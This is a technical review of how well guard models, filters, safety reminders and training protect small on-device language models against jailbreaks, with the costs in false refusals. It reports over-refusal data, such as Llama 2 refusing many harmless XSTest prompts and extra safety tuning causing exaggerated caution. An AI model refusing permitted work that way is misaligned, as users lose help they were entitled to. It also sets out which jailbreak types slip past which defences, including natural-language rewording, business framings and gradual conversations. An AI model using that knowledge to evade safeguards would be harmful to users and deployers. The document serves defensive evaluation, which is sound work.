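A tester can measure *c* without running the small model again, because a prompt filter doesn't change the replies to the prompts it lets through. The tester runs the filter on the old prompts and counts how many of the harmful replies it would have prevented. A reply filter can likewise be run on the old replies. Reminders, retokenization, SmoothLLM and further training can change any reply, so they need a complete new run.

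The estimate of *c* uses only the prompts that succeeded, which may be few. If the filter catches 58 of 64, the 95% interval for *c* runs from 81% to 96%, which corresponds to an ASR between 0.7% and 3%. If the model already refuses nearly everything, measuring what a filter adds requires a longer list of prompts.

The formula also applies only to a single attempt. If a filter catches 90% of the rewordings of a request, and its misses are independent, someone who tries ten rewordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. If the model runs offline on a phone, no server can detect the repeated attempts.

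### Near-perfect results with a large guard model

Yi and colleagues put the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 in front of four small models and sent them two kinds of jailbreak, machine-optimised text and the fictional-scene template. They also tried SmoothLLM against the same prompts.

| Model and jailbreak | No defence | Llama Guard 3 8B | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B, optimised text | 72% | 0% | 20% |
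| Phi-3.5-mini, optimised text | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| MiniCPM 1B, optimised text | 38% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, optimised text | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, fictional scene | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, fictional scene | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| MiniCPM 1B, fictional scene | 64% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fictional scene | 76% | 2% | 10% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test. With 50 prompts, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Even so, the drops are far too large to be due to chance. However, this guard has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model it was protecting, so few phones could run it.

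### Weaker results with a guard that fits on a phone

Wang and colleagues tested four lightweight defences, including the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, on all 59 of their models. They used direct prompts and ten kinds of jailbreak, but left out jailbreaks that build up gradually over a conversation because these defences check one prompt at a time.

| Defence | Effect on the average ASR | Where it did little |
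|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Roughly halved it for most methods | Cut it by only 2% for one machine-adjusted template |
| Perplexity filter | Close to zero for text optimised with the method Yi's team also used; large drops for machine-adjusted templates | Virtually no change for rewording in natural language |
| Retokenization | Down to nearly 20% for most methods | StableLM and other weak families kept rates of 20% to 60% |
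| Safety reminder | Down by 16% at most | Weak families; MobileLlama's rate rose slightly |

The perplexity filter does not catch jailbreaks written in natural text. This is a serious weakness because the most effective jailbreak in the study, repeated rewording by another language model, produces such text.

Retokenization looks like the best of the four defences, but part of its success comes from confusing the model. In one example, MobiLlama 1B read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant reply. A user with a legitimate question about identity theft might also get an irrelevant reply.

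### Why the two studies disagree

A guard model might seem to solve the whole problem in the first study but only half of it in the second. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, and no published test separates their effects.

The most obvious explanation is the size of the guard. One guard had eight times as many parameters as the other, and a larger model is more likely to recognise a request inside a long or odd prompt. The choice of jailbreaks can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used machine-optimised text. Wang's team reports that the small guard halved the ASR for most of the 11 methods, and those must include at least one of the five that optimise text. The 8-billion-parameter guard let through no successful prompt of that type.

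The results still depend heavily on which jailbreaks are tested. SmoothLLM, which uses no guard model, also brought most of Yi's rates down to 12% or less, so these particular jailbreaks seem easy to disrupt. Both of Yi's methods leave the harmful request readable in the prompt. Wang's list includes rewording that hides or justifies the request, which is harder for any filter to spot.

The questions also differ. A guard model could reasonably allow many of Wang's questions about advice and government decisions, and the *HarmBench* classifier may then have labelled the answers harmful.

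The number of models tested probably explains the least. A guard on the prompt checks only the prompt, not the model behind it, and a fixed template is the same for every model. Testing 59 models instead of four gives a steadier average, but there is no clear reason for that average to be worse.

Finally, Yi's team used the same Llama Guard model to filter the prompts and to judge the replies.

### When the filter is also the judge

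A guard model that doesn't classify a topic as unsafe will let the prompt through and may then label the answer harmless. Harmful answers mislabelled this way aren't counted in the ASR before or after filtering, so the filter seems to remove nearly all the harm.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 prompts, and 20 of those answers are on topics where the guard misses harm in both prompts and replies. Used as a filter, the guard catches 38 of the other 40 prompts. If the same guard also judges the replies, the ASR falls from 40% to 2%, a 95% reduction. A careful human reader would see it fall from 60% to 22%, a 63% reduction. Yi's results may contain a similar gap, though nobody has measured its size. Rescoring the stored replies with another judge would show it.

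Measurement error can also make a filter look less effective than it is. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) used one classifier as both filter and judge for Mistral 7B, a model slightly too large to count as small. Over 50 jailbreak prompts, filtering lowered the attack success rate only from 98% to 90%. Abdulkadir warns that the filter and the measurements share blind spots, but these would make the filter look good, so they don't explain why it looks almost useless here.

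The system's design suggests another reason. The classifier scored each prompt and its reply together for harm. In one setting, the system replaced the reply with a stock refusal whenever the score was 0.5 or more, so any original reply that reached the user had scored below 0.5. If the final judging used the same cut-off, all 45 "successful" attacks must have been stock refusals, which the classifier would have flagged because of the jailbreak text in the prompt. In that case, the filter worked much better than the reported 90% implies. Reading five of those replies would show whether they were stock refusals.

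### Filters made for small models

An 8-billion-parameter guard is too large for most phones, so some researchers have built much smaller filters. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) describe a 15-million-parameter filter that runs on an Android phone and sorts prompts into those the model should answer and those it shouldn't. They trained it on 2,440 prompts written by GPT-4o, with 20 of each kind for each of 61 categories of harm. They kept the filter separate from the model because they worried that people might download models someone had tampered with to make them unsafe once quantized.

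The test of the filter used quantized copies of seven small models, including Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, with 50 prompts from AdvBench and 120 from a second set. Each model received every prompt directly, in the fictional-scene template and in a machine-adjusted template. Without the filter, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM 2.5 gave unsafe replies to more than 80% of the direct prompts. The filter removed at least 87% of unsafe replies on average. This figure is *c* in the formula, so a model that starts at 80% would end up at about 10%.

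The team judged replies by keyword matching, so nonsensical replies may have inflated some of those starting rates. This affects the relative drop less, unless the filter catches a different share of the prompts that led to nonsense than of the other prompts.

The test also gives a real example of the gap between accuracy and *c*. All the prompts were harmful, and the filter classified 94% of them correctly, yet the drop in unsafe replies was nearer 87%. (The team may have averaged the two figures differently, which could account for part of the gap.)

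With the fictional-scene template, the unsafe rate fell to 0% for all seven models. This result may overstate how well the filter detects harmful requests, because those prompts all share the same frame and the filter may have reacted to the frame rather than the request. Sending harmless requests in the same template would show whether it did.

Nakka and colleagues also checked whether the test prompts resembled the training data. They found 26 highly similar pairs between the training prompts and AdvBench, out of 122,000 possible pairs, and concluded that the overlap was minimal. But the overlap should be measured against the number of test prompts. There were only 50 AdvBench prompts, so up to 26 of them could have had a close match in the training set. The second set had 124 similar pairs for 120 prompts. Results could therefore be worse on requests unlike any in the training data.

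Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, combine several existing filters instead of training a new one. An input check first compares the prompt with a list of harmless patterns, and a match lets it straight through. Otherwise, a set of rules and a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks can each block it. An output check then screens the reply for harmful content and for signs that the model made something up. The team tested the system with Qwen3 4B on 400 *HarmBench* prompts:

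| Setup | Harmful answers | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B alone | 63 | 15.75% |
| Full system without either check | 66 | 16.5% |
| Output check only | 27 | 6.75% |
| Input check only | 1 | 0.25% |
| Both checks | 1 | 0.25% |

The output check on its own removed 39 of 66 harmful answers, or 59%. When added to the input check, it made no difference, but the input check had left only one harmful answer to catch, so this test can't show whether the output check is worth having. Finding out would require testing with prompts that get past the input check.

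The full system was less effective on a different public set of 200 harmful prompts. Qwen3 4B alone failed to block 31% of them, and the full system failed to block 12%. The system therefore cut failures by 61%, compared with 98% on *HarmBench*. The rules may fit the *HarmBench* prompts better.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues set the input check to record its decision without stopping the prompt. The share of harmful prompts the system blocked fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A bug in an app could have the same effect, so a tester should judge what appears on the screen rather than rely on the filter's log.

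### Reminders and worked examples

Reminders add almost no overhead, but they can only strengthen a tendency the model already has. In the 59-model study, a reminder cut the average ASR of the more cautious families to between 54% and 86% of its original value. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, began one reply to a jailbreak with "Sure", then identified the request as malicious and stopped complying. H2O-Danube2 mentioned safety but still produced the harmful content, and reminders had little effect on Dolly.

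Developers sometimes add short sample conversations to a reminder as examples. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues at Peking University (a different team from the one behind the 59-model study) tested whether this helps. They compared a role prompt, which described the model as a safe and harmless assistant, with a task prompt, which described its task as giving safe responses. They then added three examples, which showed either ordinary questions and answers or refusals of harmful requests.

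The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results are only a rough guide to smaller ones. The table gives the share of replies to AdvBench jailbreaks that a guard model labelled unsafe:

| Model | No reminder | Role prompt | Role prompt, refusal examples | Task prompt | Task prompt, refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
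| Llama 2 7B | 13.5% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 21.0% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 48.0% | 9.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

Both reminders worked well alone, much better than the reminder in the 59-model study. This fits the idea that reminders depend on existing safety training, although the jailbreaks also differed. Adding examples to the task prompt mostly made results worse. The worst case was Qwen 7B with three ordinary questions and answers, where the unsafe share rose by 21.2 points to 24.7%, higher than with no reminder.

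The evidence for the team's conclusion that examples strengthen a role prompt is weak. Refusal examples produced an average gain of 2.2 points, but that figure leaves out Qwen3 8B with thinking on. Including it turns the gain into a loss of 0.9 points. Across all four prompt sets, the role prompt did very slightly worse with examples than without.

The team suggests that examples reinforce a role but distract the model from a task. It didn't test this directly, and one reminder of each kind isn't enough to establish a general rule. A developer who wants sample conversations in the system prompt should measure the ASR with and without them.

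### Training the model to resist

A filter protects only people who use the app it comes with, because someone can load the same model into another program without it. Further training changes the model's weights, so its effects remain in any program that uses those weights, at least until someone trains the model again.

The Wang and colleagues who tested 59 models also tried adversarial training on three of the weaker ones, with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters. The training jailbreaks were all of one type, a machine-adjusted template. The average ASR over all 12 methods fell from 58% to 10%, by far the largest drop in their study, but it was very uneven:

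| Type of prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The template used in training | 49% | 0% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 81% | 21% |
| Persuasive rewording | 50% | 19% |
| Gradual conversation | 43% | Almost unchanged |
| Average of all 12 methods | 58% | 10% |

The starting rates for single methods are averages of the three models' published results. For the overall average to be 10%, the nine methods other than rewording and gradual conversation must have averaged about 4% after the defence was added. Five of those nine require some skill and a program that optimises text, while a gradual conversation requires only patience. For a chat app, the gradual conversation rate, which barely changed, may therefore matter more than the overall average.

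In *EASE* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues tried to get broader protection by teaching small models to reason about whether a request is safe. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model about 10,000 harmful requests along with written safety policies, then trained the small models on the reasoning and refusals it produced. The training examples left out the policies, so the small models had to learn to reason without them.

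A model trained this way reasons about every prompt, which is slow on a phone. The second stage limits that. The team sent 10,000 jailbreak prompts to the original small model and picked 1,500 that it had failed to refuse. It then trained the new model to reason about prompts like those, but to respond directly to plain harmful requests and everyday tasks. These are the ASRs on the test part of WildJailbreak:

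| Model | Original | Trained to refuse directly | Reasons about every prompt | *EASE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The finished models reasoned about roughly 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts, under 5% of the direct requests in StrongREJECT and none of the everyday tasks. On a common-sense test, the smallest model's replies averaged 31 tokens, compared with 317 for the version that always reasons. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

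*EASE* trains models to reason about safety rather than to solve general problems. This probably explains why its result differs from the finding that thinking mode makes Qwen3 less safe.

The 1,500 difficult prompts came from the training part of WildJailbreak, and the test part contains similar jailbreaks, so its results probably overstate how well the method works. Malicious requests from real ChatGPT conversations are a harder check, and on these the ASR fell from between 29% and 40% to between 8% and 12%. Shi and colleagues also tested AdvBench requests that were reworded or placed in ready-made templates, and every ASR was 6% or lower with the defence. They report no results for gradual conversations, the type that adversarial training failed to stop.

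Their study also has a version of the filter-and-judge problem. Llama Guard 3 8B screened the training examples, picked out the prompts that the original models had failed on, and judged the final results. A kind of harm it misses could stay in the training data and then count as safe in the test, so another judge or a person needs to check a sample of the replies.

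## Choosing a filter and counting the harmless requests refused

A filter that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) can still be wrong for an app if it blocks too many harmless requests or keeps users waiting. Guard models differ widely in both respects, and their developers' headline scores often don't show these differences.

### Checking the prompt, the reply or both

A filter that reads only the prompt is quicker, but it can't use the model's answer to help identify a harmful request. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, caught only 71.6% of one set of machine-adjusted templates when it read the prompt alone.

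A filter on the reply can also catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. However, the app may have to hold back the text until the check is finished, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A phone that writes 30 tokens a second needs 10 seconds for a 300-token reply. The user, who could normally start reading almost at once, would have to wait those 10 seconds plus the time for the check.

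Some guards can read the prompt and the reply together, so checking both doesn't always require running the guard twice. With two separate filters, the false refusals can add up. If each filter wrongly blocks a different 2% of harmless requests, together they block 4%.

### Precision, recall and F1

For a filter, recall is the share of harmful prompts that it blocks, and precision is the share of blocked prompts that are harmful. Many comparisons report only F1, which combines the two:

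F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is weighted towards the lower of precision and recall. A filter with a recall of 100% and a precision of 20% has an F1 of 0.33, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.60.

F1 also depends on the share of test prompts that are harmful. Take a filter that blocks 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. If half the prompts are harmful, its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.90. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot, only about 7% are harmful. At that share, the filter's precision drops to 40% and its F1 to 0.56.

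A set made up almost entirely of harmful prompts has the opposite problem. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, ran several guards on 3,196 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. PromptGuard, a small guard from Meta, had an F1 of 0.984 but flagged all 100 harmless prompts. Blocking every prompt would have scored 0.985. Comparing recall and the false-positive rate is safer, since neither depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the set.

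### Ten guards on obvious and disguised requests

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts (935 harmful and 510 harmless) in 21 categories. Most of the harmful prompts came from public collections of direct requests and jailbreaks. Young added 135 new ones, many of which presented a harmful aim as a business or research question.

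The last two columns below are calculated from Young's figures. They are ranges because the new set also contained ten harmless prompts.

| Guard | Harmless prompts allowed | Public harmful prompts blocked | New harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 94% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
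| ShieldGemma 9B | 96% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard blocked nine in ten of the public harmful prompts but only about one in three of the new ones, possibly because it had seen some of the public prompts in training. Young concludes that every guard did substantially worse on the new prompts, but that comparison used overall accuracy, and the public group included 500 ordinary harmless conversations that most guards got right. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8% even though it blocked about the same share of harmful prompts in both groups.

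The ten guards still missed disguised requests much more often than direct ones. Together, they missed 8% to 24% of the direct requests (depending on the category), 46% of the jailbreaks shared online and 87% of the requests framed as business questions. Even the best guard caught only 7 of the 28 requests framed this way.

Some of those misses may be reasonable decisions. One published example of a disguised attack asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Many people ask that for good reasons. A developer who writes disguised prompts for a test should have someone else confirm that the prompts are harmful.

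In the same test, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B blocked 50% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so it apparently gave no clear verdict on the other 38%. In some cases, it began to answer the request instead of labelling it, so an app should never display the guard's own text. An app that treats an unclear verdict as a block would stop 87% of the harmful prompts and 34% of the harmless ones, compared with 50% and 26% if it let those prompts through.

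### Fourteen guards and one setting

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 texts. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard had the highest recall, catching 84.0% of the unsafe texts, while OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 24.9%. The team argues that recall matters most because missing harm is worse than a false alarm.

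But Qwen Guard's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 46% of the safe texts, compared with 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen Guard labels texts "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and much of its false-positive rate comes from Harsh and colleagues counting "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe cuts the false-positive rate to about 7%, but it also cuts recall to 46.8%, which moves Qwen Guard from first place to tenth. It still catches nearly twice as many unsafe texts as gpt-oss-safeguard at about the same false-positive rate, so it looks like the better guard on this test under either setting.

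The test is less informative about harmful requests, because all the safe texts and 73% of the unsafe ones are fragments of web text that an automatic toxicity score sorted into the two groups. On 103 HarmBench prompts, each of the five guards with the highest overall recall caught at least 99%. On 154 StrongREJECT prompts, four of the five caught all of them and Qwen Guard caught 55%.

Artificial Analysis ran its comparison in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which made several of the guards tested, but says it did the analysis independently. It sent each guard 7,232 prompts from ToxicChat, XSTest and a third public set, and averaged the guard's F1 scores on the three sets. It found that some guards catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones, and it doesn't name a single best guard. It measured speed on data-centre chips, so those results don't show how long a guard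 would take on a phone.

A comparison is fairer when every guard has the same limit on false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) sets each guard's threshold so that it flags no more than 5% of safe items, then compares how many harmful ones it catches. This requires a graded score, and guards that reason before deciding tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few of their decisions. The threshold should be chosen using different prompts from those in the final test, or the result will look slightly too good.

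### Do larger guards do better?

Larger guard models are not reliably better than smaller ones. Harsh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between size and recall, which could easily be chance with 14 guards. In Young's test, the smaller guard was more accurate in both the Llama Guard 3 family (59.9% against 48.4%) and the ShieldGemma family (62.4% against 54.7%).

Those two results don't show that small guards are better either. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 36% of the harmless prompts and the 8-billion-parameter version blocked 3%, so the small one may have blocked more prompts of every kind. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of its instructions, a much wider gap than between the two sizes.

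The clearest evidence that larger guards work better comes from Meta. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) reports an English F1 of 0.939 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 0.899 for the 1-billion-parameter version. The larger guard also flagged fewer harmless items, 4% against 9%, so it wasn't just trading one type of error for the other. But the test set was Meta's own, and both guards may score higher on it than they would on others.

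*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared a 300-million-parameter classifier with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller classifier scored higher on both test sets. Its F1 was 0.79 against 0.74 on one, but both classifiers did poorly on the other, ToxicChat, with F1 scores below 0.25.

Training and thresholds therefore seem to matter at least as much as the guard's size. This makes size a less convincing explanation for why Yi and colleagues got near-perfect results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard while Wang and colleagues only halved the ASR with the 1-billion-parameter version.

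### What fits on a phone

An 8-billion-parameter guard takes up 14.9 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Compressed to 4.5 bits per weight, it would still need about 4.5 gigabytes and would be the largest part of the app, since a 3-billion-parameter model compressed the same way needs less than half as much.

Fedorov and colleagues shrank the 1-billion-parameter version from 2.8 gigabytes to 0.44. They removed some of its layers and trained it to work with 4-bit weights and to imitate the 8-billion-parameter guard. They also cut its output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to 20, since a guard only has to output "safe" or "unsafe" and a category number. On a Motorola Razr phone, the compressed model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds.

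In English, the compressed guard did about as well as the uncompressed one, wrongly flagging 8.4% of harmless items. It wrongly flagged 13.5% in German and 13.0% in Vietnamese. A developer should therefore count false refusals separately for each language.

Guards that explain their decisions take longer. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes guards for AI agents that operate a phone's screen. These guards read screenshots and write a short rationale. One with 1.6 billion parameters typically took 5.6 seconds on a recent high-end phone chip and used 1.1 gigabytes of memory. A text guard of the same size that writes a single word should be faster.

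### Filters for an ordinary processor

Much simpler programs can check a prompt in milliseconds. Majhi and colleagues tested five classifiers that identify jailbreaks by counting words and short strings of letters. They took between 3.4 and 67 milliseconds on a server's processor, without a graphics chip. Every classifier had an F1 of about 0.96 when the test prompts came from the same nine collections as the training prompts.

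The team then trained the classifiers on four collections and tested them on the other five. F1 fell below 0.43, and the best classifier caught only 27% of the harmful prompts. The classifiers also gave wrong answers with high confidence, so sending only the low-confidence cases to a larger guard didn't help much.

The four training collections consisted largely of jailbreak texts, while the test included AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which contain mostly direct requests. The classifiers had probably learned to recognize jailbreak templates. A filter like this could be useful as an extra check for known templates, but it shouldn't be the only check.

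The same study reports that Llama Guard 3 1B caught nothing. Majhi and colleagues explain that this guard looks for harmful content and that jailbreak wording isn't harmful in itself. That can't be the whole reason, because the guard also caught none of the direct requests, and Young found that it blocked 58% of harmful prompts. A fault in the setup seems more likely.

Another light method uses a small model to turn the prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then classifies the list. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a recall above 94.7% in about 38 milliseconds. Such a filter may handle unfamiliar wording better because it compares meanings, but it needs the same test on collections it wasn't trained on.

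### Small models' replies as a warning

Cai and colleagues used small models' vulnerability to jailbreaks to protect large ones. A jailbreak written for a large model often works on a small one too, at least in some attempts. Before the large model runs, a model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 draft replies. Llama Guard 2 checks each draft along with the prompt, and the system refuses the request if it flags more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe.

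This reduced the share of jailbreaks that got through by an average of 32% compared with using the same guard on the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for machine-optimised text but only 8% for machine-adjusted templates. The check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds on a data-centre chip. It let through 98% of everyday harmless prompts, compared with 88% for a perplexity filter.

The method makes less sense when the protected model is small. It requires running an 8-billion-parameter guard model on 20 drafts, whereas a phone could generate the actual reply and check that instead.

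### Measuring false refusals

Ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or an email, rarely trigger a refusal, so testers also use harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest has 25 such prompts of each of ten types. Some use a word that has both a violent and an innocent meaning, and others ask about violence in a video game or about a historical event.

Röttger and colleagues read every reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refuses and then answers anyway. In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Adding a safety reminder to Mistral 7B raised its full and partial refusals together from 1.6% to 18.8%. Developers who add a reminder should therefore rerun the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones.

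XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate. A small model's incoherent replies to harmless prompts need their own label, because they aren't refusals but don't help the user either.

Guards differ widely in how many of these prompts they flag. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new chip that also presents its developer's own guards, tested six guards on the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The developer's 4-billion-parameter guard flagged 7.2% of them, Llama Guard 4 flagged 10.6%, Qwen3Guard 4B flagged 82.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. But gpt-oss-safeguard flagged very few safe texts in the test by Harsh and colleagues. It follows a written policy that the tester supplies, so its results may depend heavily on that policy.

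A third group should contain harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. A test with only plain harmless requests would not have shown the rise in false refusals in Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 3B. The set should also include harmless questions on the app's subject. In the biology study, two small models refused 83% and 87% of the harmless questions.

Users experience the filter and the model together. If the filter blocks a share *f* of harmless requests, and the model refuses a share *m* of those that get past it, then:

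total false refusals = f + (1 − f) × m

Phi-3-mini refused 23.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. If a filter blocked 10% of those prompts at random, the share blocked or refused would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.232, or about 31%. If the filter blocked only prompts that the model would have refused anyway, the share would stay at 23.2%. Running the filter and the model together shows which figure is closer to the actual rate.

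### When safety training goes too far

Researchers saw early on that more safety training could make models refuse more harmless requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the replies much less harmful. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

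Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those and the harmful prompts would have missed the damage done by the extra examples. The right number of examples will differ for other models and data.

### Scoring both errors together

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the guard comparison, launched a Safety Index that penalises both harmful answers and false refusals. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations and takes a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The requests concern harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids arguments about borderline advice. The company runs open-weight models locally without filters, so their results are for the models alone.

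The index covers 56 models. Its main charts separate open-weight models from the others but not small models from large ones, so it isn't clear how many of them fit on a phone. A developer would need to look for the exact model and size on the leaderboard.

A single score can also hide a big difference that most app makers would care about. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for the other third. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86, and so would one that refused 88% and answered 82%.

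### When almost every request is harmless

Test sets contain far more harmful prompts than most apps receive. Suppose that 10 of an app's 10,000 requests are harmful, and that its filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 harmless requests | about 200 | about 9,790 |

Only 9 of the 209 blocked requests are harmful, a precision of 4%. On a test set where half the requests were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94. A person who made 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused once every two or three days.

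The filter would prevent fewer than 9 harmful answers, because the model would have refused some of those 9 requests itself. Pal measured an ASR of 16% for Llama 3.2 1B on direct prompts. If the filter catches the same share of the prompts that the model would answer, it prevents one or two harmful answers and wrongly refuses 200 harmless requests. If all 10 harmful requests were jailbreaks, with Pal's ASR of 65.6%, it would prevent about six harmful answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers would be, and the developer of a homework app may decide differently from the developer of a recipe app.

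For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to show that a filter comes close to this rate. Even if the filter blocked none of them, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate would extend to 1.5%. Bringing the upper limit below 0.1% would take about 3,800 harmless requests with none blocked. These should be ordinary requests of the kind the app receives, because XSTest's prompts are unusually confusing and would overstate the everyday rate.

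A second check can reduce false refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) offers a guard with 0.8 billion parameters to screen every request and one with 4 billion for apps that can accept more delay. If the larger guard checked only the 209 flagged requests, most users wouldn't notice the delay. If it cleared 90% of the harmless requests and confirmed 8 of the 9 harmful ones, the app would block 8 harmful requests and about 20 harmless ones. The phone would still need room for both guards, and the larger one may well make some of the same mistakes as the smaller one.
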